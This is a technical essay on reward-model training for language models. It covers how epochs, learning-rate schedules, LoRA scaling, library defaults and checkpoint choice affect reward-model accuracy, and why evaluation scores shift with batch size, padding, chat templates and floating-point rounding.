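Ouyang and colleagues also found that a reward model can overfit within a single epoch. Their labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, and each answer appears in $K-1$ of them. The team first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, so when a prompt had nine answers, one pass over the data could use the same answer in eight separate updates.

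They solved this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt in the same batch and averaging the loss over them. Each answer then affected only one update per epoch, and a batch of 64 prompts could hold up to $64\times36=2{,}304$ comparisons. This also saved compute, because the model scored nine answers once each, instead of doing the 72 scorings that 36 separate pairs would require. The model no longer overfitted, and its validation accuracy and loss improved considerably.

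One epoch over a dataset that lists every pair from a ranking as a separate row isn't comparable with one epoch over a dataset that has a single pair per prompt. A team that copies InstructGPT's learning rate and single epoch but shuffles the pairs would reproduce the overfitting that InstructGPT avoided by keeping all the pairs from a prompt in the same batch.

More recent reports from developers of large models support the rule. *Command A* describes a "catastrophic collapse in performance" when reward models went through the same data a second time. Cohere instead trained for one epoch on about 4 million lower-quality samples, then on about 350,000 better ones. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a single epoch worked better than longer schedules for a reward model based on the 72-billion-weight Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Ye and colleagues also stopped after their 155 steps because longer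 training led to overfitting.

### Reports that more training did no harm

Other teams have trained for longer without trouble. Malik and colleagues cite four papers with strong results from two or more epochs, and eight of the 18 best reward models in their own sweep were trained for two. Singhal and colleagues trained reward models for five epochs to study how margins change during training, and found that accuracy on held-out pairs had not dropped significantly by the end. They used the five-epoch models only for that study, and the reward models they used to train chatbots had usually gone through one or two epochs.

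Yang and colleagues chose two epochs for their LoRA reward models. The loss on a validation set, made up of 1% of the training data, leveled off during the second epoch and did not improve in the third. When they trained all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model, they used only one epoch because they considered full fine-tuning more prone to overfitting.

Part of the disagreement may come from what each team measured. Ouyang and colleagues report a rise in validation loss, while Singhal and colleagues report stable accuracy, and both can happen in the same run, as the example of answers A and B showed. But differences in measurement can't explain all of the disagreement. Yang and colleagues tracked the loss, and it didn't rise in their third epoch. The shuffled pairs at OpenAI lowered accuracy as well as raising the loss.

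LoRA is a more promising explanation, since Singhal and colleagues also used it, with a rank of 16. From the second epoch to the fifth, the margins of most of their training pairs stayed close to zero and hardly changed. Their reward models had evidently not memorized most of the data, so they had little chance to overfit. The updates may have been too small to memorize it in five epochs. LoRA probably had enough capacity, since at rank 16 it typically adds several million weights to a model of this size, which should be plenty for the 18,000 labels in the smallest of their three datasets. One could test the LoRA explanation by training the same base model with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, for one, two and three epochs each, and recording both loss and accuracy.

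Dataset size seems to matter less. Training beyond one epoch caused problems with both Ye and colleagues' 5,000 pairs and Cohere's 4 million samples, although a second epoch might be expected to do more damage on a small dataset, where there are fewer general patterns left to learn. The number of updates cannot be the deciding factor either, because Yang and colleagues' LoRA models went through about 50,000 updates, far more than the reward models that overfitted.

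### Why "one epoch" is an incomplete description

Two reward models can both have trained for one epoch on the same data, with the same batch size and the same peak learning rate, and still have received quite different training. The reason is the schedule. After any warmup, a cosine schedule that falls to zero sets the learning rate at step $t$ to

$$\eta_t = \frac{\eta_{\max}}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right),$$

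where $\eta_{\max}$ is the peak and $T$ is the planned number of steps. A developer who plans two epochs and stops after one gets only the first half of the curve. The table compares three runs of 625 steps, ignoring warmup. The last column adds up the rates over the whole run, with a step at the peak rate counting as one.

| Schedule | Rate at step 156 | At step 313 | At step 469 | At step 625 | Sum of rates |
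|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, planned for one epoch | 85% of peak | 50% | 15% | 0% | 313 |
| Cosine, planned for two epochs, stopped after one | 96% | 85% | 69% | 50% | 511 |
| Constant | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 625 |

The run that stopped halfway ends at half its peak learning rate, or at 55% if the schedule falls to 10% of the peak, as InstructGPT's did. If the schedule falls to zero, the run's learning rates, summed over all steps, total 64% more than those of the completed one-epoch run, so its weights have probably moved further from where they started.

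Stopping a run while the learning rate is still high may also make accuracy vary more between seeds. Each update moves the weights towards whatever suits the current batch. In a completed schedule the late updates are tiny, so the peculiarities of individual batches largely average out. If a run stops at half the peak rate, the last few batches affect the final weights more, and the seed determines which pairs those batches contain. The five-seed SD of 1.1 points in *ActiveUltraFeedback* comes from a recipe with a constant learning rate, and a schedule that decays to zero might have given a smaller spread.

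Learning-rate schedules also complicate learning curves, which show loss or accuracy at successive points of a run. In a three-epoch run with a cosine schedule, the learning rate is still at 75% of its peak after the first epoch and at 25% after the second. Accuracy may improve late in the run because the falling rate lets the weights settle, even if the model learns nothing new from the repeated pairs. The curve can then make extra epochs look more useful than they are. If Yang and colleagues' learning curves came from three-epoch runs, the flat loss in the third epoch is also less informative than it seems, because the rate was by then too low for the model to change much. A fair comparison of one epoch with two requires separate runs, each with a schedule that finishes.

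Warmup causes a similar problem on a smaller scale. Most of the reward models that Ye and colleagues trained had 32 warmup steps, about a fifth of the 155 training steps. The same 32 steps would be about a tenth of a two-epoch run and a negligible part of a 25,000-step run.

### Which checkpoint to keep

Training software can save the weights several times during a run, and the developer has to decide which of these checkpoints to keep. The simplest rule is to keep the last one, which requires no validation data and comes after the learning rate has finished decaying. But this works only if the planned length was right. If the reward model began to overfit halfway through, the last checkpoint will be worse than an earlier one.

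Zhu and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. This guards against overconfidence but may discard the most accurate checkpoint, because loss and accuracy don't always improve together. *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026), a small study of an image classifier, supports choosing by loss. The classifier's validation loss was lowest around epochs 4 to 6 and then rose, while its validation accuracy fell from 74.8% at epoch 6 to 73.6% at epoch 9. The checkpoint with the lower loss was therefore also more accurate, but a 1.2-point difference in a single run is weak evidence for a general rule.

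In experiments with chatbots, by contrast, more training helped even as validation loss rose. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned a chatbot on written example answers for 16 epochs. Its validation loss got worse after the first epoch, but further training improved its scores from both a reward model and human judges. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the same pattern for models trained on long worked solutions. Their validation loss rose substantially with more epochs while their accuracy on reasoning tasks kept improving. These results may not carry over to reward models. A chatbot's validation loss measures how well it predicts the exact wording of an example, but a good answer can use different words. A reward model's loss and accuracy both measure how well it predicts which of two answers is preferred, so they should diverge less.

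The third option is to choose by accuracy, as Singhal and colleagues did when they trained until accuracy on held-out pairs stopped rising. Accuracy is closest to what papers report, but it is noisy, so picking the highest value tends to select a checkpoint that scored well by chance. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and their measured accuracies fluctuate independently with an SD of 0.5 points. The best of the ten will score, on average, about 0.8 points above their mean. If the developer chooses the checkpoint on the benchmark itself, the published score includes this gain, and a second team that repeats the run but keeps the last checkpoint will fall short by about that much on average.

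Choosing the checkpoint on separate data avoids this. Zhu and colleagues selected checkpoints on a validation set and plotted the loss on a test set used for neither training nor selection. The validation set must also be independent of the training data. Ouyang and colleagues divided their data by user, so that no user's prompts appeared in both sets. If a developer instead splits the pairs at random, and several pairs share a prompt, the validation set will contain answers the model has trained on. Memorizing those answers then improves the validation results too, so the developer may not notice the overfitting.

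## Learning rate, and its interaction with the number of steps

A higher learning rate can partly make up for fewer training steps, and more steps can partly make up for a lower rate. One team's published learning rate can therefore fail for another team, even if both train for one epoch.

### Too low and too high

Because AdamW moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, the sum of the learning rates over a run roughly limits how far any weight can move. One epoch on the Tulu mix with batches of 256 pairs takes 1,055 steps. If the rate declines linearly to zero over that epoch, the rates add up to 0.0005 with a peak of $1\times10^{-6}$ and 0.0105 with a peak of $2\times10^{-5}$.

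Moving each head weight by only 0.0005 can outweigh its random starting value, typically around 0.015, because 4,096 small changes in the right direction add up while the random values largely cancel. Suppose the hidden states of the chosen and rejected answers differ by 0.1 in every number. The starting weights then contribute about $\sqrt{4096}\times0.015\times0.1$, or 0.1, to the margin, in a random direction. Training the head can add up to $4096\times0.0005\times0.1$, or 0.2. At a tenth of that learning rate, training could add only 0.02, and the random starting values would still decide many pairs unless changes elsewhere in the model made up for it. A reward model trained at too low a learning rate therefore tends to have small margins, which small changes in training or scoring can flip.

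Training can also change the weights so much that it erases what the model learned earlier. Weights in a large language model are typically around 0.01 to 0.02 in size, so a limit of 0.0105 on the change to each weight means that training could change many of them by about as much as their own value. The model may then lose knowledge that the preference pairs don't teach, such as the facts it needs to detect errors in an answer.

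At even higher rates, training diverges. Suppose the loss along some direction is $\tfrac{1}{2}c\theta^2$, where $\theta$ is the distance from the best value and $c$ is the curvature. A plain gradient step at rate $\eta$ multiplies $\theta$ by $1-\eta c$. If $\eta c = 0.1$, the distance shrinks by 10% per step. If $\eta c = 2.1$, each step overshoots to the other side and lands 10% further away, so the distance keeps growing with more steps. AdamW rescales its steps, which changes the rate at which divergence begins, but it can overshoot in the same way.

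### How rate and steps substitute for each other

Suppose each step moves a weight by $\eta(\mu+\xi)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\mu$ is a consistent part that reflects the whole dataset, and $\xi$ is a random part that depends on which pairs are in the batch and has standard deviation $s$. After $n$ steps at a constant rate, the consistent part has moved the weight by $\eta n\mu$. The random parts partly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of $\eta s\sqrt{n}$. Halving the rate and doubling the steps leaves the consistent movement the same and cuts the standard deviation of the random movement by 29%.

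Changing the number of steps can't always compensate for a change in learning rate. Stopping sooner doesn't fix a rate so high that updates overshoot, and on a fixed dataset, training for more steps eventually means repeating preference pairs, which risks overfitting.

Batch size also affects the learning rate a developer needs. Quadrupling the batch leaves a quarter as many steps per epoch and halves the random part of the gradient. With plain gradient descent, the developer would have to quadruple the learning rate to get the same consistent movement per epoch. Adam and AdamW divide each update by the recent size of the gradient, so when the random part dominates, halving it doubles the consistent part of each update. With a quarter as many steps, the total consistent movement is then half what it was, and doubling the learning rate restores it.

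Two reward models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) show how much these settings matter. The model card Ai2's *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 8B RM* gives a peak rate of $3\times10^{-6}$, batches of 256 and a linear schedule. For an earlier reward model in its Tulu 2.5 series, Ai2 used $5\times10^{-6}$, batches of 64, and a linear decline to zero after a short warmup. Both trained for one epoch. On the 270,000 pairs of the Tulu mix, the first recipe would take 1,055 steps and the second 4,219, and the summed rates would be

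$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times1{,}055\times3\times10^{-6} = 0.0016 \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}\times4{,}219\times5\times10^{-6} = 0.0105.$$

The peak learning rates differ by a factor of 1.7, but the learning rates summed over all steps differ by a factor of 6.7. Even if we halve that factor to allow for the noisier small batches, the second recipe gives the model over three times as much training.

The table compares these two recipes with three others, using the same 270,000 pairs for both Ai2 models.

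| Reward model | Peak rate | Batch size | Steps | Schedule | Sum of rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ai2, Tulu 3, 8B | $3\times10^{-6}$ | 256 | 1,055 | Linear to zero | 0.0016 |
| InstructGPT, 6B | $9\times10^{-6}$ | 64 prompts | 516 | Cosine to 10% | 0.0026 |
| Ye and colleagues, 35B | $8\times10^{-5}$ | 32 | 155 | Cosine to 10% | 0.0067 |
| Ai2, Tulu 2.5 | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 64 | 4,219 | Linear to zero | 0.0105 |
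| *ActiveUltraFeedback*, 8B with LoRA | $2\times10^{-5}$ | 128 | 950 | Constant | 0.0190 |

Ye and colleagues' peak learning rate is 27 times that of Tulu 3, but the rate summed over all steps is only four times as large because their run had just 155 steps. The peak rate alone would seem reckless for training all the weights of a 35-billion-weight model.

### The RewardBench 2 sweep

Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models at learning rates of $1\times10^{-6}$, $3\times10^{-6}$ or $2\times10^{-5}$, for one to three epochs. They ran most of the early experiments on Tulu 3 8B SFT, a chat model fine-tuned only on example answers. They also used two later versions of that model (after DPO and after reinforcement learning), as well as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. They trained on the Tulu mix, the Skywork collection or both.

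The paper gives scores for only some of these runs. Ai2's *Model Card for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2* adds 18 runs on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, including some at $2\times10^{-6}$ and $4\times10^{-6}$. The table combines the two sources. Multiple scores in a cell come from runs with the same listed settings. A dash means neither source gives a score.

| Base model | Data | Peak rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
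|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | $1\times10^{-6}$ | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | $3\times10^{-6}$ | 60.0, 59.1 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | $2\times10^{-5}$ | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | $3\times10^{-6}$ | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Both | $3\times10^{-6}$ | 67.9 | – | – |
| Tulu 3 8B RL | Both | $1\times10^{-6}$ | 64.8 | 68.7 | – |
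| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Tulu | $3\times10^{-6}$ | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | $1\times10^{-6}$ | 66.4 | 67.5 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | $3\times10^{-6}$ | 69.4, 67.5, 65.7 | 68.1 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork | $1\times10^{-6}$ | 66.6 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork | $3\times10^{-6}$ | 70.5 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | $1\times10^{-6}$ | 70.4 | 72.4 | – |
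| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | $2\times10^{-6}$ | 71.9 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | $3\times10^{-6}$ | 72.8, 71.9, 71.7 | 72.1 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | $4\times10^{-6}$ | 72.7 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | $2\times10^{-5}$ | 67.2 | 62.1 | – |

The paper lists three more reward models trained at these rates, with scores of 42.0, 21.9 and 6.1. They scored poorly because the researchers deliberately flipped preferences in their training data, not because of the learning rate.

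The clearest result is that a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ lowers scores. After two epochs, reward models trained at this rate score about 10 points lower than those trained at $3\times10^{-6}$, both for Tulu 3 8B SFT on the Tulu mix and for Llama on the combined data. The seed SD of about 1.1 points is far too small to explain this gap. After one epoch the gaps are already 4 to 5 points. The models had seen each pair only once by then, so the high rate itself must have lowered the scores, rather than repeated pairs.

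The category scores are consistent with the model losing earlier knowledge, but they don't prove it. For Tulu 3 8B SFT after two epochs, raising the learning rate from $3\times10^{-6}$ to $2\times10^{-5}$ lowers scores by 20.3 points on Ties, 14.7 on Focus, 12.7 on Safety, 12.6 on Factuality and only 4.9 on Math, while Precise Instruction Following rises by 1.9. These models still score well above random guessing, so the training did not diverge. (The category headings are in the wrong order in the paper's table of epochs, but in the right order in its table of best models.)

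The difference in scores between $1\times10^{-6}$ and $3\times10^{-6}$ is smaller. The table allows eight comparisons of these rates with the same base model, data and number of epochs. If we average the repeated runs, the higher rate gives better scores in seven of the eight, by 0.6 to 3.9 points. The largest gain is for Llama on the Skywork data, which also has the fewest steps per epoch. We would expect this if the low rate had left the models undertrained.

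A second epoch helps most at the lowest learning rate. It adds an average of 2.5 points at $1\times10^{-6}$ and 1.2 points at $3\times10^{-6}$, but subtracts 3.9 points at $2\times10^{-5}$. If batch size, data and schedule stay the same, the learning rate summed over all steps is proportional to the peak rate times the number of epochs, so the next table orders the runs by that product.

| Peak rate × epochs | Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu mix | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, both datasets |
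|---|---|---|
| $1\times10^{-6}$ | 57.2 | 70.4 |
| $2\times10^{-6}$ | 60.1 (two epochs) | 71.9 (one epoch), 72.4 (two epochs) |
| $3\times10^{-6}$ | 60.0, 59.1 (one epoch), 60.0 (three epochs) | 72.8, 71.9, 71.7 |
| $4\times10^{-6}$ | – | 72.7 |
| $6\times10^{-6}$ | 63.5 | 72.1 |
| $9\times10^{-6}$ | 61.9 | – |
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | 55.6 | 67.2 |
| $4\times10^{-5}$ | 52.9 | 62.1 |
| $6\times10^{-5}$ | 49.8 | – |

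In both columns, the scores rise to a peak or plateau and then fall. Runs with the same product of learning rate and number of epochs also score about the same. On Tulu 3 8B SFT, three epochs at $1\times10^{-6}$ score about the same as one epoch at $3\times10^{-6}$. On Llama, two epochs at $1\times10^{-6}$ and one at $2\times10^{-6}$ are half a point apart. So within this range, a second epoch seems to help mainly by adding more training, which a higher learning rate can also provide.

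### What the sweep cannot separate

Most settings in the sweep have only one published run, and the repeated runs show that comparing single runs is risky. Llama's three one-epoch runs on the Tulu mix at $3\times10^{-6}$ scored 69.4, 67.5 and 65.7, an SD of 1.9. Training for a second epoch scored 68.1, which is 1.3 points below the first of these runs but 0.6 above the average of all three, so relying on one run can reverse the apparent effect of the extra epoch. The model card doesn't document how the three runs differ, but the seed is the obvious candidate.

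The same problem affects the finding that eight of the eighteen best models were trained for two epochs. Each of the eighteen is the top run for one combination of base model and data, and a setting with more runs has more chances to produce the top score. For Llama, Ai2 lists 13 one-epoch runs and only five two-epoch runs. The count shows that training for two epochs can produce competitive reward models, but not how it compares with training for one epoch on average.

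Adding an epoch also increases the number of steps, but it repeats the data too. Separating these effects would require comparing two epochs on half the data with one epoch on all of it, using the same number of steps. As with Yang and colleagues' larger training set, part of the advantage of combining the two collections could come from longer training, since an epoch on both has 4.4 times as many pairs as an epoch on Skywork alone. But Tulu 3 8B SFT reached only 66.1 after three epochs on Skywork, compared with 67.9 after one epoch on both, so the new data probably helped too.

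The paper does not state the batch size, the schedule or whether training updated all the weights, so another team cannot calculate the summed learning rates. It also reports no runs between $4\times10^{-6}$ and $2\times10^{-5}$, a fivefold gap in which performance starts to fall. InstructGPT's rate of $9\times10^{-6}$ is within this gap.

The results for 70-billion-parameter models don't show whether larger models need lower learning rates. Ai2's best model of this size, based on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, scored 76.1 after one epoch at $3\times10^{-6}$, the same setting as the best 8-billion-parameter Llama model. But Malik and colleagues trained only five 70-billion-parameter models, using settings that had already worked on the smaller ones.

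### Why LoRA needs a higher rate

*ActiveUltraFeedback* also tuned its reward models on RewardBench 2, trying learning rates of $3\times10^{-6}$, $5\times10^{-6}$ and $2\times10^{-5}$ with one, two or three epochs. The best setting was $2\times10^{-5}$ for two epochs, which it also used in its seed experiments. On the same base model, that setting had lowered Malik and colleagues' score by about 10 points.

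LoRA probably explains much of the contrast. It multiplies the product $BA$ by a factor $\alpha/r$ before adding it to a layer. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, the scaling constant $\alpha$ is 16 and the rank $r$ is 64, so the factor is 0.25. Each entry of $BA$ is a sum of 64 products, and common software defaults give the entries of $A$ an initial SD of 0.009 in a layer with 4,096 inputs. If Adam moves every entry of $B$ by $\eta$, the products partly cancel, and a typical entry of the layer changes by about

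$$0.25\times\sqrt{64}\times0.009\times\eta \approx 0.018\,\eta.$$

A full fine-tuning step would change a pretrained weight by $\eta$, 55 times as much as an initial LoRA step at the same learning rate. The difference narrows once LoRA's matrix $A$ moves too, but early in training a LoRA rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ changes the pretrained layers less than a full fine-tuning rate of $1\times10^{-6}$. LoRA software normally trains the head directly at the full rate, so the head's updates are not reduced in this way. Over 950 steps at a constant $2\times10^{-5}$, a head weight could move by 0.019, which is more than its typical starting value.

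The two teams also used different data and possibly different batch sizes and schedules, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of LoRA. *ActiveUltraFeedback* gives no scores for the eight settings that did worse, so the learning rate may have mattered a lot or hardly at all. The best rate, $2\times10^{-5}$, was also the highest that team tried, and a higher one might have worked better.

### Sensitive or insensitive?

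OpenAI found that changing InstructGPT's learning rate by up to 50% made little difference to the reward model. A 50% change either way covers a threefold range, from $4.5\times10^{-6}$ to $1.35\times10^{-5}$, around a rate that already worked. The RewardBench 2 sweep found a larger effect, but over a twentyfold range. In Ai2's Llama runs on the combined data, doubling the rate from $2\times10^{-6}$ to $4\times10^{-6}$ changes the one-epoch score by less than the 1.1 points that separate the three runs at $3\times10^{-6}$. At $2\times10^{-5}$, the score is about 5 points lower.

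Ye and colleagues' findings are harder to reconcile with InstructGPT's. They trained reward models on answers accompanied by critiques, short assessments written by a language model. They found that training from LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta, was sensitive to hyperparameters (the settings a developer chooses before a run), so they chose the learning rate separately for each source of critiques, from $5\times10^{-5}$, $8\times10^{-5}$ and $1.6\times10^{-4}$. The highest is only 3.2 times the lowest, so the width of the range cannot explain why they saw sensitivity and OpenAI did not.

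Ye and colleagues suggest that LLaMA2-7B was vulnerable because it is relatively small and had no instruction tuning, so differences in the style of the critiques affected it more. Their benchmark results make this plausible. Without critiques, the LLaMA2-7B reward model averaged 49.7% over the four main sections of RewardBench, no better than guessing. A 35-billion-weight base model reached 56.5%, and an instruction-tuned version of it reached 69.5%. A reward model that has learned so little probably has many margins near zero, and a modest change in the learning rate could reverse the sign of many of them. The learning rates were also high, so some may have been near the point where training becomes unstable.

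Some of the sensitivity may have been noise. Ye and colleagues selected the rates on 195 validation examples, where an accuracy of 60% has a sampling error of about 3.5 points. Comparisons between the three rates are more precise than that because they used the same examples, but small differences would still be unreliable. The tuning could also affect the paper's main comparison. If the baseline without critiques was not tuned over the same three rates, part of the reported benefit of critiques for LLaMA2-7B may come from the extra tuning.

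### Library defaults

A team that can't find a learning rate in a paper may leave the setting at its software's default. In TRL, Hugging Face's widely used training library, the default is well above most published rates for full fine-tuning. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives $5\times10^{-5}$ for versions 0.7.4 and 0.11.1. An unofficial copy of the documentation gives $1\times10^{-4}$, which suggests that the default has since doubled. The new default would be 11 times InstructGPT's rate and 33 times the $3\times10^{-6}$ that did best in the RewardBench 2 sweep.

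The default batch size makes the difference larger. TRL 0.11.1 uses batches of eight pairs per GPU, so one epoch of UltraFeedback's 61,000 pairs takes about 7,600 steps on a single GPU. If the learning rate declines linearly from $5\times10^{-5}$, the rates at each step sum to 0.19, ten times the largest sum in the table of recipes. Small batches make the steps noisier, so the weights would move less than this sum suggests, but an 8-billion-weight model would still be at serious risk.

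These defaults may suit other uses better. The example in the TRL documentation trains a model with only 0.6 billion weights, and small models usually tolerate higher rates. For LoRA, the unofficial copy recommends about $1\times10^{-3}$, which is 50 times the rate that *ActiveUltraFeedback* chose. The copy also warns developers who add LoRA to an ordinary language model to list the head explicitly among the parts to train. Otherwise, the head may keep its random starting weights, whatever the learning rate.

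The starting points in other libraries are no safer. EasyDeL's example configuration for reward models uses $2\times10^{-5}$ for one epoch, the rate that performed worst in the RewardBench 2 sweep. According to NVIDIA's *Reward Model Training in NeMo RL*, the library's default reward-model configuration shares its template with supervised fine-tuning, so developers should check that the inherited settings suit a reward model. A team reproducing a paper that names only the library also needs the version number, because an unset learning rate in TRL can default to either of two values, depending on the version.

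## Scoring the same reward model twice: batch size, precision and chat templates

A trained reward model's accuracy can depend even on batch size, the number of answers the scoring software processes at once.

### The RewardBench case

*A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, a post in Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, describes a user who changed only the evaluation batch size. The user scored the reward model beaver-7b-v1.0-cost on 985 preference pairs from UltraFeedback. Accuracy was 42.9% at a batch size of 1, 47.6% at 2 and 48.0% at 3. The rise of 5.1 points, or about 50 pairs, is more than four times the standard deviation of 1.1 points across seeds in *ActiveUltraFeedback*.

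The accuracies are below 50% because this is a cost model, which gives higher scores to more harmful answers. It had little basis for ranking UltraFeedback's answers, and its average margin was close to zero.

The RewardBench team traced part of the problem to how the software prepared the text. They stopped it from truncating long answers and moved the padding (filler tokens that make all the texts in a batch the same length) from the right to the left. Lambert then rescored this model and two others.

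| Reward model and set-up | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Batch 5 | Batch 20 | Range in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver, wrong template, no fixes | 43.1% | – | – | 47.7% | – | 45 |
| Beaver, wrong template, with fixes | 46.6% | 47.8% | 47.9% | 46.7% | 46.5% | 14 |
| Beaver, correct template, with fixes | 45.2% | – | 46.0% | 45.6% | 46.1% | 9 |
| Older OpenAssistant model, with fixes | 59.0% | – | – | 59.9% | 60.0% | 10 |
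| Strong model, with fixes | 76.4% | – | – | 77.1% | 77.6% | 11 |

The post describes both wrong-template rows as lacking the fixes, but it then contrasts the two, so the second row presumably includes them. If so, the fixes account for most of the improvement, cutting the change between batch sizes 1 and 5 from 45 pairs to one.

For the strong model, the accuracies of 0.764, 0.771 and 0.776 correspond to 753, 759 and 764 correct pairs, a net change of 11. Lambert concluded that an error of 1 to 3% is unavoidable on most results. To judge that estimate, we need to separate fixable software faults from the rounding that remains in correct software.

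### Faults that developers can fix

The worst fault appeared in a reward model based on DeBERTa, a small language model. Lambert put five copies of one text into a single batch, and the scores ranged from −1.98 to −2.74. A reward model with a different architecture gave all five copies exactly −1.1133. Lambert blamed missing batch support for DeBERTa in Hugging Face's Transformers library, which gave no warning. Dropout left on by mistake would produce the same pattern, because it affects each copy differently.

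DeBERTa reward models can score batches correctly. *How Fast Can Reward Models Score?* (Pulipaka, Katta and Peddireddy, 2026) used one as its main test case. The model's scores at batch sizes 1 and 8 were identical on a CPU and differed by at most 0.0016 on a GPU.

Truncation causes a different error. As *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes, a typical reward model computes its score from the hidden state of a special end token. If the software cuts off the end of a long answer without putting the end token back, it reads the score from the last remaining word. Lambert found this error with a reward model based on Mistral-7B.

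Padding can also make the software read the score from the wrong token. Some code finds the last real token by counting the tokens that are not padding, which fails when the padding is on the left. If a text has four padding tokens followed by six real ones, the last real token is at position ten, but the code reads the score at position six, which is the second real token. A batch of one text usually has no padding, so the error usually appears only in larger batches.

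In early 2025, developers changed how the Transformers library's classification models find this token (*Fix how we compute the final non-padding token for ForSequenceClassification models*), but BioGPT kept the old counting method until June 2026. Sun's *Fix left-padding token selection in BioGptForSequenceClassification* reports that BioGPT had been giving wrong scores for left-padded text without warning. The left padding that helped RewardBench would therefore have caused errors in BioGPT. The same weights can get different accuracies in two versions of the library.

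A reward model with the wrong number of outputs in its head can be scored incorrectly at any batch size. Hugging Face's standard classification software returns one number per class, and a reward model normally needs only one. Lambert found that many public reward models have more. For some there is a good reason, such as scoring several qualities separately, but the evaluation code must then combine the outputs correctly. If it takes only the first, it may measure something other than overall quality.

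Chat templates are the formatting that marks where the user's turn and the answer begin and end in a language model's input. Reward models learn from text in one template. For the beaver model, using the wrong template lowered the average score of chosen answers from 3.61 to 2.68 and that of rejected answers from 3.77 to 2.77. Because both averages fell by similar amounts, the average margin between them changed little, and accuracy at a batch size of 1 changed by only 1.4 points. The margins of individual pairs can change much more.

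Changing the wording around an answer can have a far larger effect. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested five fixed reward models on moral comparisons from the ETHICS dataset. The models scored between 41.7% and 58.5% when the prompt was a constant yes/no question, and between 69.3% and 78.7% with an instruction that matched the task. If a benchmark specifies its test items but not the surrounding text, scores could differ by this much.

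The number of test items can change too. According to the post, a function in Accelerate, Hugging Face's library for running models on several GPUs, may add or remove items when it divides the data. The two accuracies then come from slightly different test sets.

### Why correct software still gives different scores

Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. The common format bfloat16 keeps about two or three significant decimal digits, and just above 1.0 its values are 0.0078 apart. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. If the two small numbers come first, their sum of 0.0043 is more than half of that spacing, and the total rounds up to 1.0078. If 1.0 comes earlier, each small number is too small to change it, and the total stays at 1.0. In float32, which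 uses twice as many bits, both orders give the same result.

A language model performs billions of such additions for each text. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that GPU software divides long sums into blocks and adds up each block separately. The batch size affects how the software divides the sums, and therefore the rounding.

Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines, which found that in a typical pass through a language model, the order in which a GPU adds numbers doesn't depend on which parallel calculations finish first, although many people had assumed it did. A commercial service gives varying results mainly because its batch size changes with the number of other users. Rerunning the same evaluation command on one machine will therefore usually give exactly the same accuracy. This doesn't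 show that the accuracy is insensitive to rounding, because each run adds the numbers in the same order.

Precision also matters when the software stores the final score. In bfloat16, scores between 4 and 8 come in steps of 0.031, so two answers of slightly different quality can get the same score. RewardBench (Lambert et al.) counts a tie as an error, so ties can only lower accuracy, whereas order-of-addition errors can raise or lower it.

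A number format can fail completely if its range is too small. Float16 is more precise than bfloat16 but cannot hold numbers above 65,504. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) reports that values in the language model Gemma-3-4B exceeded that limit in float16, making most of its hidden states invalid. A reward model built on Gemma-3-4B could fail in the same way.

### How many pairs can change

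To estimate how many pairs have margins close enough to zero for rounding to reverse them, take the strong model from the RewardBench case. At a batch size of 1, its average margin was 2.64, and 76.4% of its margins were positive. If the margins follow a normal distribution, the mean must be 0.72 SDs above zero, which makes the SD about 3.7. The density of margins at zero is then

$$f(0) = \frac{\varphi(0.72)}{3.7} \approx 0.084,$$

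where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. So about 8 of the 985 pairs have a margin between 0 and 0.1, and another 8 have one between −0.1 and 0.

If scoring the model again changes the margins by an average of $\delta$ in either direction, the expected number of pairs that cross zero is

$$N \approx 985 \times f(0) \times \delta \approx 83\,\delta.$$

Some of these pairs go from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. If both directions are equally likely, the net change is typically about $\sqrt{N}$.

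| Average change in margin | Expected pairs that flip | Typical net change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.25 | 0.05 points |
| 0.03 | 2.5 | 0.2 points |
| 0.1 | 8 | 0.3 points |
| 0.4 | 33 | 0.6 points |

The strong model's net change of 11 pairs seems too large to be caused by rounding. For a change of 11 to be within two SDs of zero, at least 30 pairs must have flipped, which requires an average margin change of nearly 0.4. The average margin over all 985 pairs also fell by 0.013 between batch sizes 1 and 20. If each margin changed independently, the individual changes would also need an SD of about $0.013\times\sqrt{985}$, or 0.4, to move the average that far.

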